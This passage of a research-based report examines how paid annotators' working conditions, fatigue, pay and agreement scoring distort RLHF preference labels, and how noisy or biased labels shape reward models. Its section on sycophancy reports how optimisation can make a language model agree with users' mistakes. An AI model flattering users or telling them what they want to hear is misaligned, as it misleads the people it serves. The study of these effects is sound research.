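Very few published studies follow annotators through full working days of preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators chose between two responses, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.03 when they used Du's own method, which has sliders for support and opposition. These figures are too uncertain to use in planning shifts, because Du doesn't explain how the study measured quality, each method had only five annotators, and people were, surprisingly, faster with several sliders than with a single choice.

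Some researchers simulate fatigue instead. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and tiredness over two working days, using simulated annotators whose fatigue rises after set numbers of labels. The simulation can show how a schedule would perform if people tired that way, but not whether they do.

Vendors and developers could answer much of this question from their own records if they logged the time of every label and spread repeated or known-answer pairs randomly across the day. Without random placement, an annotator who gets harder prompts in the afternoon will look tired even when they are not.

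### The rater-state hypothesis

Strain might change what tired annotators prefer, as well as making their choices noisier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress start to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. The stress could come from distressing prompts in the comparison task itself, or from other work such as safety labelling. If so, stressed annotators would be more likely to choose the condolences over the checklist in the example of the woman arranging her father's funeral.

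If p₀ is the usual probability of choosing the comforting response, f the share of labels from strained annotators, and δ the amount by which strain changes their probability, then:

$$P(\text{comforting response preferred}) = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose annotators are normally evenly split between two responses, but strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points in those labels. Annotators would then choose the comforting response 53% of the time overall, and the reward gap would move from 0 to 0.12 in its favour. Because annotators share this bias, it would not average out.

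Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the effect exists. They instead cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, and general research on how mood affects judgement. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because an exhausted annotator might just as easily lose patience with condolences and choose the checklist.

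Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's main prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records that only developers and vendors have, including who made each judgement and what that person had worked on before. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. To test for cause and effect, they suggest comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. They also plan a pilot study of emotional validation in publicly available models, but it can only test their measurements, since a developer may have made a model warm on purpose.

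## Do paid annotators behave like survey respondents?

Most survey respondents answer a questionnaire once, as a favour or for a small reward, and their answers have no consequences for them. Professional annotators answer much the same question hundreds of times for a wage, and can lose their jobs if their work is scored poorly. Training and practice should reduce confusion about what a question means, but deadlines make satisficing more tempting. Scoring also pushes annotators to give the answer a reviewer expects, a pressure mostly absent from surveys.

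### Pay by the task or by the hour

An annotator who gets $5 for a comparison that should take 15 minutes earns $20 an hour at the expected pace, and $60 an hour by finishing in five minutes. Paying by the task should therefore strengthen every response effect that comes from saving effort, such as choosing by length. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure annotator agreement, warns that a flat rate per item disadvantages slower and more careful annotators. It adds that bonuses for accuracy can help, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are.

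Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush only if the employer pays for all the time careful work takes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by a union of Google workers and a campaign group, quotes a rater at the vendor Telus who was paid only up to the estimated time for each task, so spending ten minutes on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, taking that long would pay $7 an hour.

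Hourly workers who aren't paid for waiting also have a reason to work slowly, because they lose money if they finish early and no other task is available. Two-thirds of the 160 workers in the study spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. When workers slow down for this reason, response times partly reflect how much work is available, which makes them less useful for spotting careless annotators.

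### Rates and deadlines in 2025 and 2026

Thousands of people rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Ten current and former workers described the job to the Guardian, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the investigation in full. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", who included teachers, writers and people with PhDs. HR Grapevine (2025), citing Wired, reports $18 to $22 for super raters hired through subcontractors and $28 to $32 for those GlobalLogic hired directly. The median in the union's study was $15.

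Job advertisements suggest that specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance that ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

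One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 within about six months, for tasks with roughly 500 words per response. Reading two such responses takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute, so the change would have cut the time left for checking facts and deciding from about 26 minutes to 11. Another rater started with no time limit, but supervisors later told her to "just get the numbers done".

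Google said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact" its models. So although the accounts are good evidence about the working conditions of people who compare AI responses, they don't show that rushed labels were used to train a reward model.

Workers have alleged similar rules in lawsuits against Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of training data. A former worker sued in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused payment when tasks ran over their time limits. Gazetteer SF describes a similar allegation in a later suit. Scale AI disputed the first worker's claims but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement, which a court has preliminarily approved, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over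 Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The same complaint alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about monitoring on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not found wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Such monitoring can reveal that someone has left the task, but a screenshot of two responses doesn't show whether the annotator read them.

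Time limits can also affect which items get labels. In the study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet estimated task times, and more than half of those workers said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and 33% did so every week. If careful annotators skip long comparisons, a larger share of the labels for long responses will come from people who skim.

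The survey recruited workers through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. It also included search raters and content moderators. Its percentages are therefore poor estimates for annotators in general, but they show that short deadlines occur at more than one employer.

### Repetition, training and changing rules

Annotators who judge thousands of similar items can settle on one interpretation of the question, which survey respondents rarely can. Repetition should therefore reduce random error, but not the bias caused by a wrong interpretation.

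Good training should reduce differences in how annotators interpret a question. In the delivery van experiment, teaching people a standard changed their choices more than rewording the question did. But Eckman and colleagues say in their 2026 course that annotators commonly get a PDF of instructions and no feedback, and start production work immediately. They recommend that annotators first pass a test on items with agreed answers and have a way to report ambiguous rules early.

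Working annotators describe conditions closer to common practice. In the union's study, 87% said they were sometimes given tasks without adequate training. One fact-checker said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession.

Frequent revisions to the guidelines can make annotators' labels inconsistent over time, a problem that a single survey doesn't have. The Guardian reported that in April 2025 GlobalLogic's raters received guidelines under which a response that repeated a user's hate speech no longer counted as a safety violation, as long as the model had not generated it. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. If annotators labelled the same response unsafe in January and safe in May, both labels would be correct under the guidelines in force at the time, but a reward model trained on both would receive contradictory information. Developers can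 avoid this conflict by recording which version of the guidelines applied to each label.

### Answers that avoid extra work

Motivated misreporting is survey researchers' term for avoiding answers that trigger follow-up questions. For example, someone who has just answered five questions about a car they own may falsely say they don't own a motorcycle. This habit may have affected the labels in Beck and colleagues' tweet study.

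Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested something similar in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Participants checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had taken from tables. Some only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to correct any errors they found. Those who had to make corrections accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Overall, participants spent about as long on incorrect figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

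This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because people have less reason to look for errors when reporting one means extra work. Either way, the developer gets labels that understate the number of mistakes.

In preference labelling, a required explanation is the feature most likely to make annotators avoid an answer. If the interface asks for a written reason when an annotator chooses "much better" but not "slightly better", annotators may start to rate clear winners as slightly better after a few dozen comparisons. The winner in each pair stays the same, so measuring agreement about winners will not reveal the problem. But a reward model trained on strength of preference will learn gaps that are too small, and a developer who keeps only strong preferences will discard many useful pairs. Similarly, if annotators must give a reason only when they flag a response as unsafe, they may flag fewer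 unsafe responses.

Professional annotators should be more prone to this than survey respondents, because they see the same form often enough to learn its shortcuts. The effect should be strongest when annotators are paid by the task or have a tight time limit. Annotators who are paid for all their hours lose no pay by writing a reason, though they may still find it tedious.

A developer could test whether annotators avoid "much better" to get out of giving a reason by requiring reasons for that rating from a random half of them. If "much better" becomes rarer over the first few days in that half only, the requirement is probably changing the labels. Requiring a reason for every choice removes the incentive to avoid any one rating, but it slows every comparison.

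### Scoring people by agreement

Companies often check an annotator's answers against those of a supervisor or the majority of other annotators. This catches people who click at random, but it also rewards annotators for predicting other people's answers.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the short explanation of why the sky is blue, and 40 prefer B. Two annotators chosen at random will agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Suppose the company then scores annotators by how often they match the majority, and 20 of those who prefer B realise that short answers usually win. If they switch to A, the split becomes 80 to 20, and agreement rises to 68%. The company may conclude that quality has improved, although the labels now reflect annotators' preferences less accurately. The fitted reward gap between A and B also grows from 0.41 to 1.39.

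People who don't know what others think have no reason to report anything but their own preference, since it is also their best guess about everyone else's. As annotators learn which responses usually win, through scores, feedback or discussions with colleagues, they have more reason to choose the response they expect others to prefer. Professional annotators get far more of this information than survey respondents do.

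Agreement between annotators is a better check when the guidelines determine the right answer, such as whether a response includes a required warning. Annotators who predict what others will say then usually choose the same label as those who follow the rules. But the majority can be wrong. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a mostly straight group of annotators might rate as harmless. They still recommend monitoring agreement in real time, which makes sense for finding unclear instructions but is risky for scoring annotators.

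Discussion can have the same effect as scoring. One worker told the Guardian that GlobalLogic raters who disagreed held "consensus meetings", where the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this work, told the newspaper that people with more motivation or cultural capital tend to sway the group. Meetings can also correct mistakes. To measure how much raters agree independently, a company needs to keep the labels from before the meeting.

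Strict accuracy targets penalize raters for honest disagreement. A GlobalLogic worker in the union's study said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover many of the responses they saw. If a company applied that target to preferences and treated another person's choice as the correct answer, hardly any raters could meet it by answering honestly.

### Why agreement figures can't be compared

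Published agreement figures for chatbot preferences are much lower than 97%, but they measure different things. The last column of the table adjusts for chance:

| Whose choices were compared | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's annotators with each other | 72.6% | about 50% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
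| One of Bansal and colleagues' workers with a majority of three | 62.7% | about 55% | 0.17 |
| Wu's participants with the labels in Anthropic's dataset | 56% | 50% | 0.12 |

The second and third rows have almost the same raw agreement, but the way Bansal and colleagues scored ties raised the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between one person and a majority is also usually higher than agreement between two individuals, because a majority is less erratic.

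Even the adjusted figures depend on how different the responses are. If annotators choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, two of them will agree on 61% of pairs with a reward gap of 1 and on 91% of pairs with a gap of 3. A project can therefore raise its agreement just by using easier pairs.

The way companies select annotators makes them even harder to compare with survey respondents. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators partly on whether they ranked responses as its researchers did, which should have raised agreement among them. But a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, so high agreement does not show that a company has chosen its annotators well.

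### Experts, users and outsiders

Expertise should reduce non-attitudes, because a specialist is more likely to have a real opinion and to notice an error. But this only helps on subjects the specialist knows. Google's raters used to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, Android Authority reports, but in December 2024 Google told its contractors to stop skipping them, according to the Guardian. Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One super rater said he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he knew nothing about.

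A rater who can't follow the physics in a response can still judge its tone, layout and apparent confidence. If training keeps only the winner and drops the note, the reward model will learn from that judgement as it would from a physicist's. The same problem can affect how companies evaluate annotators. A business specialist who worked for Outlier told the union's researchers that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their work.

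In 2024, the researchers who run Arena compared expert and ordinary judgements by asking graduate students to judge pairs of responses that visitors to the site had already voted on. The students checked facts online and spent several minutes on each pair. They agreed with the visitors between 72% and 83% of the time, depending on the student and the models. Two students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

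The visitors therefore did fairly well, although experts agreed with each other somewhat more in one of the two comparisons. The study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of judging one's own conversation, because the visitors had written the prompts themselves. A visitor who disagreed with a student may have missed an error or may have known what they wanted.

Anthropic's figure of 63% is lower, but its researchers were not necessarily experts on the subjects of the conversations. Their advantage was that they knew more about what the company wanted.

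Most paid annotators judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote, and have to guess what that person wanted. This should make them rely more on guidelines and on their idea of a typical user. When annotators share an idea of that user, they can agree and still be wrong about the person who asked. In the example of the woman arranging her father's funeral, only she knows whether she wanted a checklist or condolences.

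Users who judge their own conversations avoid this guesswork but may prefer responses that agree with them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert discusses whether developers should therefore have someone other than the user label a prompt, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman. Having someone else label would be difficult in long conversations, because the next turn depends on which response the annotator chooses. Outside raters, like those who judged PRISM prompts for Broukhim and colleagues, have no personal belief at stake, but they know less about what the user needed.

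### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also save effort by pasting the task into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The study had only 44 workers, and its task involved writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Chatbots have also become much better since then, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often annotators use them today.

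By 2026, researchers were also worried about AI agents that complete whole tasks without a person. The course by Eckman and colleagues includes a comparison by Gordon and others of how common these agents are across online sample providers.

Comparing responses takes less time than writing a summary, so annotators may be less tempted to use a chatbot for it. But choices copied from a chatbot are harder to detect than copied summaries, because they contain no text to analyse. Requiring annotators to explain their choices makes a chatbot more tempting, since it can write the explanation too.

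If many annotators use the same chatbot to choose their labels, the developer pays human rates for AI feedback. The labels also pick up the chatbot's biases, which can include a preference for the first option. Agreement rates are unlikely to reveal this. Suppose honest annotators agree 70% of the time, and a third of all annotators copy a chatbot that always gives the same answer and agrees with honest annotators equally often. Both annotators would be copying in only one pair out of nine, so overall agreement would rise to just 73%, which looks like a small improvement in quality.

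### Which survey findings should carry over?

The table lists how each survey finding should differ for professional annotators, with the closest evidence. Most predictions come from reasoning about the job, because few experiments have varied pay, deadlines or scoring while people compared chatbot responses.

| Survey finding | Expected change for professional annotators | Has anyone tested it? |
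|---|---|---|
| People answer without having an opinion | More common when annotators can't skip unfamiliar subjects, less common among matched experts | Not directly. Studies of repeated ratings used research participants |
| Wording changes answers | Weaker after good training, but any remaining bias affects every label | Partly, with paths on a map |
| People tend to say yes | Stronger when "yes" is the quickest answer | Partly, with AI-suggested figures |
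| People use scales differently | Weaker after shared practice | Partly. Art specialists still differed widely after seeing reference paintings |
| The order of options matters | Stronger under tight deadlines | Order yes, but not the effect of deadlines |
| Earlier items affect later answers | Stronger, because the items are similar and numerous | Yes for tweets, but not for preferences |
| People tire and take shortcuts | Stronger late in a full day, partly offset by practice | Yes for simpler labels, but barely for preferences |
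| People avoid answers that create work | Stronger, because annotators learn the form | Yes for suggested figures, and less clearly for tweets |
| People skip instructions | Weaker if they must pass a test, stronger if the rules keep changing | Not directly |
| People give the answer they think others expect | Stronger when scores or jobs depend on agreement | Workers describe it, but no clear experimental test |

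## What do flawed labels do to the reward model?

Random errors narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse responses, but the better response usually still scores higher. Errors that annotators share train the reward model to favour the wrong qualities, and optimisation can turn a small undeserved reward into a large change in behaviour.

### Random flips shrink the reward gap

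Suppose people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If annotators accidentally reverse one label in ten, A's recorded share is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, and the fitted gap falls to 1.05. When a fraction e of the labels flips at random, a true share p becomes:

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

The last column of the table shows roughly how many times more labels a developer needs to tell which of two similar responses people prefer:

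| Labels flipped | Recorded share for A | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 × |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 × |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If random errors flip fewer than half of the labels, the better of two responses still wins most comparisons, so the main cost of these errors is that the developer has to buy more labels.

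A smaller gap does no harm by itself. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, so halving every gap leaves its choices unchanged. PPO is sensitive to the size of the rewards, but a developer can compensate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If errors halve the gaps, halving the penalty restores the original balance.

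This works only if the errors shrink every reward gap equally. Suppose annotators who check the facts choose an accurate response over an inaccurate one 80% of the time, and all annotators choose a bulleted list over plain paragraphs 65% of the time. If 60% of annotators guess instead of checking, annotators overall choose the accurate response only 62% of the time. The reward gap for accuracy, measured in log-odds, falls from 1.39 to 0.49, while the gap for lists stays at 0.62. If the two rewards add up, the reward model will score an inaccurate list above an accurate paragraph. This happens even though no annotator prefers inaccuracy, because the errors affect only judgments of accuracy, which take more effort.

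### A shared bias adds a false reward

Now suppose A and B are equally good but A is longer. One annotator in ten always picks the longer response, and the others split evenly. A wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it 0.20 higher than B when the gap should be zero.

With 100 labels, the margin of error on this gap is about 0.39, so the developer can't tell that the gap exists. The margin falls to 0.04 with 10,000 labels and 0.004 with a million, but the gap stays at 0.20.

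A bias like this can also reverse the ranking of two responses. If the other nine annotators prefer the shorter response 54% of the time, the longer one still wins 51.4% of all comparisons.

Some shared errors eventually average out, such as a misunderstanding that affects a whole team for one week. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that correlated errors reduce the effective number of independent labels, so averaging them out takes more data than if the errors were independent.

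### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment, also tested how flipped labels affect a reward model. Wu made five versions of a training set of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained two models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

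According to curves fitted to the results, flipping 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average reward gap, and flipping 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, then fell to chance with 50%. Wu concludes that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, does not show this damage.

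The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of the shrinkage. If a model fits its labels perfectly, the gap for a pair on which people split 95 to 5 halves when about 15% of labels are flipped, and the gap for a nearly even pair halves at about 25%. The smaller model's 16% is within this range, but the larger model's 33% is too high, since under the formula every gap should halve by 25%. The larger model may not have fitted its labels closely in one pass over the data, or the curve, which was fitted to only five flip rates, may be inaccurate.

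Changes in ranking are better evidence of harm. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean model about which response was better on 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen without any flips, because retraining a model from a different random start also changes its ranking of responses with similar scores.

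Wu then tested best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the selected responses. Selecting with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, which shows that the rankings had become worse. It inevitably disappeared at 50%, because those labels contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

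Another test flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest gaps or on those with the largest. Flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while flipping the large-gap pairs left it largely intact. Wu takes this as evidence that errors on ambiguous pairs do the most damage.

This result is hard to explain. If people split 52 to 48, reversing every label changes the split to 48 to 52, which should matter far less than turning 95 to 5 into 5 to 95. Wu does not specify how the gaps used to sort the pairs were measured, so the experiment needs repeating before developers rely on its result. Reversing every label on close pairs is also harsher than what unsure annotators do, which is closer to choosing at random.

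As the labels got worse, the smaller model's scores also became more correlated with response length, rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. This is probably because length is easier than quality to learn from noisy labels. With 50% flipped, the rank correlation with length was 0.39. Those labels contained no information about length, so this correlation came from the model or its training rather than from annotators.

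### Do larger and newer models cope better?

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. A model that kept 79% of a peak accuracy of 70% would score about 55%, when guessing scores 50%. The 79% figure came from one of the 7-billion-parameter models, so size did not guarantee robustness.

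Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and labels on a seven-point comparison scale. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

These percentages are not comparable with Wu's flip rates, because a random label on this scale favours the wrong response only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses about 11% of them.

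Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved labels one step along the scale. Accuracy showed no clear decline, even when they moved every label. They call these changes "systematic shift noise", but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the errors largely cancelled out. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when all annotators overstate their preferences, or all favour longer responses.

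Random flips can also hurt the finished language model. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a method that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%.

Studies of checkable rewards also disagree about how much error is safe. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong rewards as with none. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable drops in performance at error rates of 20% to 30%, and no safe threshold. Neither study used human preferences, but their conflicting results are a reason not to assume that one error rate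 is safe for every model and task.

### How length and style become rewards

The length bias in human labels can be small. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Some of that difference may be because the longer responses were better.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by using a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature and keeping the rest roughly the same. They compared the choices of four reward models (2 billion to 27 billion parameters) to the majority of three human judgements. The reward models preferred the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time, and the longer version 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human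 majority's on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. The labels favored the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one used it. A reward model always picks the response with the higher score, so if two responses differ only in structure, even a tiny reward for structure decides every comparison. The models' higher rate of 89.5% for structure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training strengthened the preference. People also liked the structured versions, and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. Jargon is better evidence of a false reward, because the training labels favored it only slightly, but the models preferred it much more strongly than people did.

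Attempts to remove a reward model's bias towards long answers can leave it biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then lengthened the correct ones from about 170 words to 480. An older model scored the longer answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, scored them lower and sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

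### How optimisation magnifies a small bias

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse mathematically how it can grow from a slight bias in the labels.

In the first stage, the reward model learns from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, its reward is 0.20 higher. Whether the model favours agreement overall depends on the average gap across such pairs, so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. If annotators choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average gap is −0.28, and the reward model favours correction.

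In the second stage, the developer trains the language model to score highly while staying close to its original behaviour. In the simplest case, every agreeing response scores Δ more than every correcting one. If β is the strength of optimisation, ideal training changes the odds of agreement like this:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\beta \Delta}$$

Suppose the original model agrees with the mistake 30% of the time and the gap is 0.20:

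| Strength of optimisation (β) | Agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The annotators' bias is the same in every row. Best-of-N has a similar effect. If four responses differ only in whether they agree with the mistake, picking the best one selects a response that agrees whenever at least one does, which also happens 76% of the time. Real responses differ in many ways, so the effect is usually weaker. If the model never agrees with the mistake to begin with, there is no agreement for optimisation to amplify.

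Shapira and colleagues tested the second stage on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N made a language model more sycophantic as N increased, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic.

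This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation, and it also means the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The experiment doesn't establish that annotators caused the gaps, because Shapira and colleagues did not trace them to labels. Some reward models may have been unable to identify the right answer. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues supports the link to annotators. It found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

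### Are better training methods enough?

Better training methods can largely correct for random errors in labels. If a developer knows that 10% of labels flip at random, and 74% of the recorded labels favor one response, the true share is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8, or 80%. A corrected training loss can then recover the original reward gap of 1.39. The developer still needs more labels than if none had flipped, because the correction can't restore the lost information.

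The same correction makes a shared bias worse. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, the formula treats this as a real preference weakened by noise and raises the rate to 56%, which increases the false reward for the longer response from 0.20 to 0.25.

Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. They flipped labels either at random or in a pattern that favoured shorter responses. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to resist noise, and GAPO, their own method, gives less weight to pairs whose learned preference is fragile. The table shows how often each method identified the preferred response:

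| Method | No flips | 20% random flips | 20% flips based on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% |

Random flips did little damage here, but flips based on length hurt every method, and Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. This is possibly because once a model has learned to favour short responses, correct labels for long ones look like errors. GAPO held up best under both kinds of flips but did not reliably find the bad labels. In a separate test with 20% random flips, only about 30% of the pairs it weighted least had flipped labels.

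A method can do better if it models what causes the errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each label is wrong from features such as length, and its method outperformed losses that assume uniform noise. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and could check the estimates against the truth. With real annotators, researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether long responses win because annotators are lazy or because those responses are better.

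Even the overall error rate is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. If annotators had made those errors at random, a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the recorded labels, yet GAPO matched 66.8%. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the errors follow a pattern that models can learn.

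Separate parameters for each annotator help when people have different biases. If Ana favours length more than Ben does, a model can estimate the difference between them, but the estimate doesn't show whether Ben is neutral or also biased. Removing some annotators also requires deciding whose labels to trust, and that decision can change many results. Ghafouri and colleagues reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts by removing the less consistent raters. Position effects are easier to correct if the software randomises and records the positions.

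Developers can also correct the reward after training, but the correction may cause a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had enough published evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend testing a correction on responses the model produces after optimisation, because a fixed set of comparisons may not reveal the new problem.

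### Which response effects do the most damage?

The table ranks response effects by the damage to expect from errors of similar size:

| Expected damage | Response effects | Result | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Favouring one position, or reacting to earlier items, when the software shuffles both | Mostly cancels, with slightly smaller gaps | Yes |
| Medium | Guessing without a preference, careless clicking, changing one's mind at random | Smaller gaps | Yes, unless the errors fall mainly on one quality |
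| High | Choosing by length or format, sharing a misreading of "helpful", following the expected majority, favouring agreement with the user | A false reward | No |

The size of a flaw can change the order. If annotators guess on 90% of pairs, the reward model will be worse than one with a barely detectable preference for length. Position effects also belong in the bottom row if the software always shows a new model's responses in the same place.

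The effects of wording and layout are harder to classify, because they add a false reward only if they change which qualities people notice, rather than just how strict people are. Kern and colleagues found that models trained on tweet labels learned different patterns depending on how the labelling task was arranged, but no comparable experiment has measured the effect on a reward model for chatbot responses.

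Selecting annotators by agreement can worsen the effects in the bottom row, because it tends to remove people who guess and keep those who all choose the longer response.

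## Which changes to the task improve the feedback?

In one experiment, splitting long responses into short claims made annotators slightly more accurate but slower. Suggestions from AI are riskier, because annotators tend to follow them and AI judges have response effects of their own. The best evidence that a change helps is the quality of a model trained on the labels. Accuracy against a known answer is weaker evidence, but it is better than agreement among annotators, which a shared bias can raise. Researchers trained models in earlier tests of ratings, ties and screen layout, and in three studies of the newer changes described here. One of the three trained simulated robots, another trained language models on feedback from AI judges, and the third fine-tuned language models using passages that people had marked as good or bad.

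### Comparing claims instead of paragraphs

An annotator comparing two long answers has to remember one while reading the other. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make this easier with an interface that breaks both responses into claims:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping the original words where possible.
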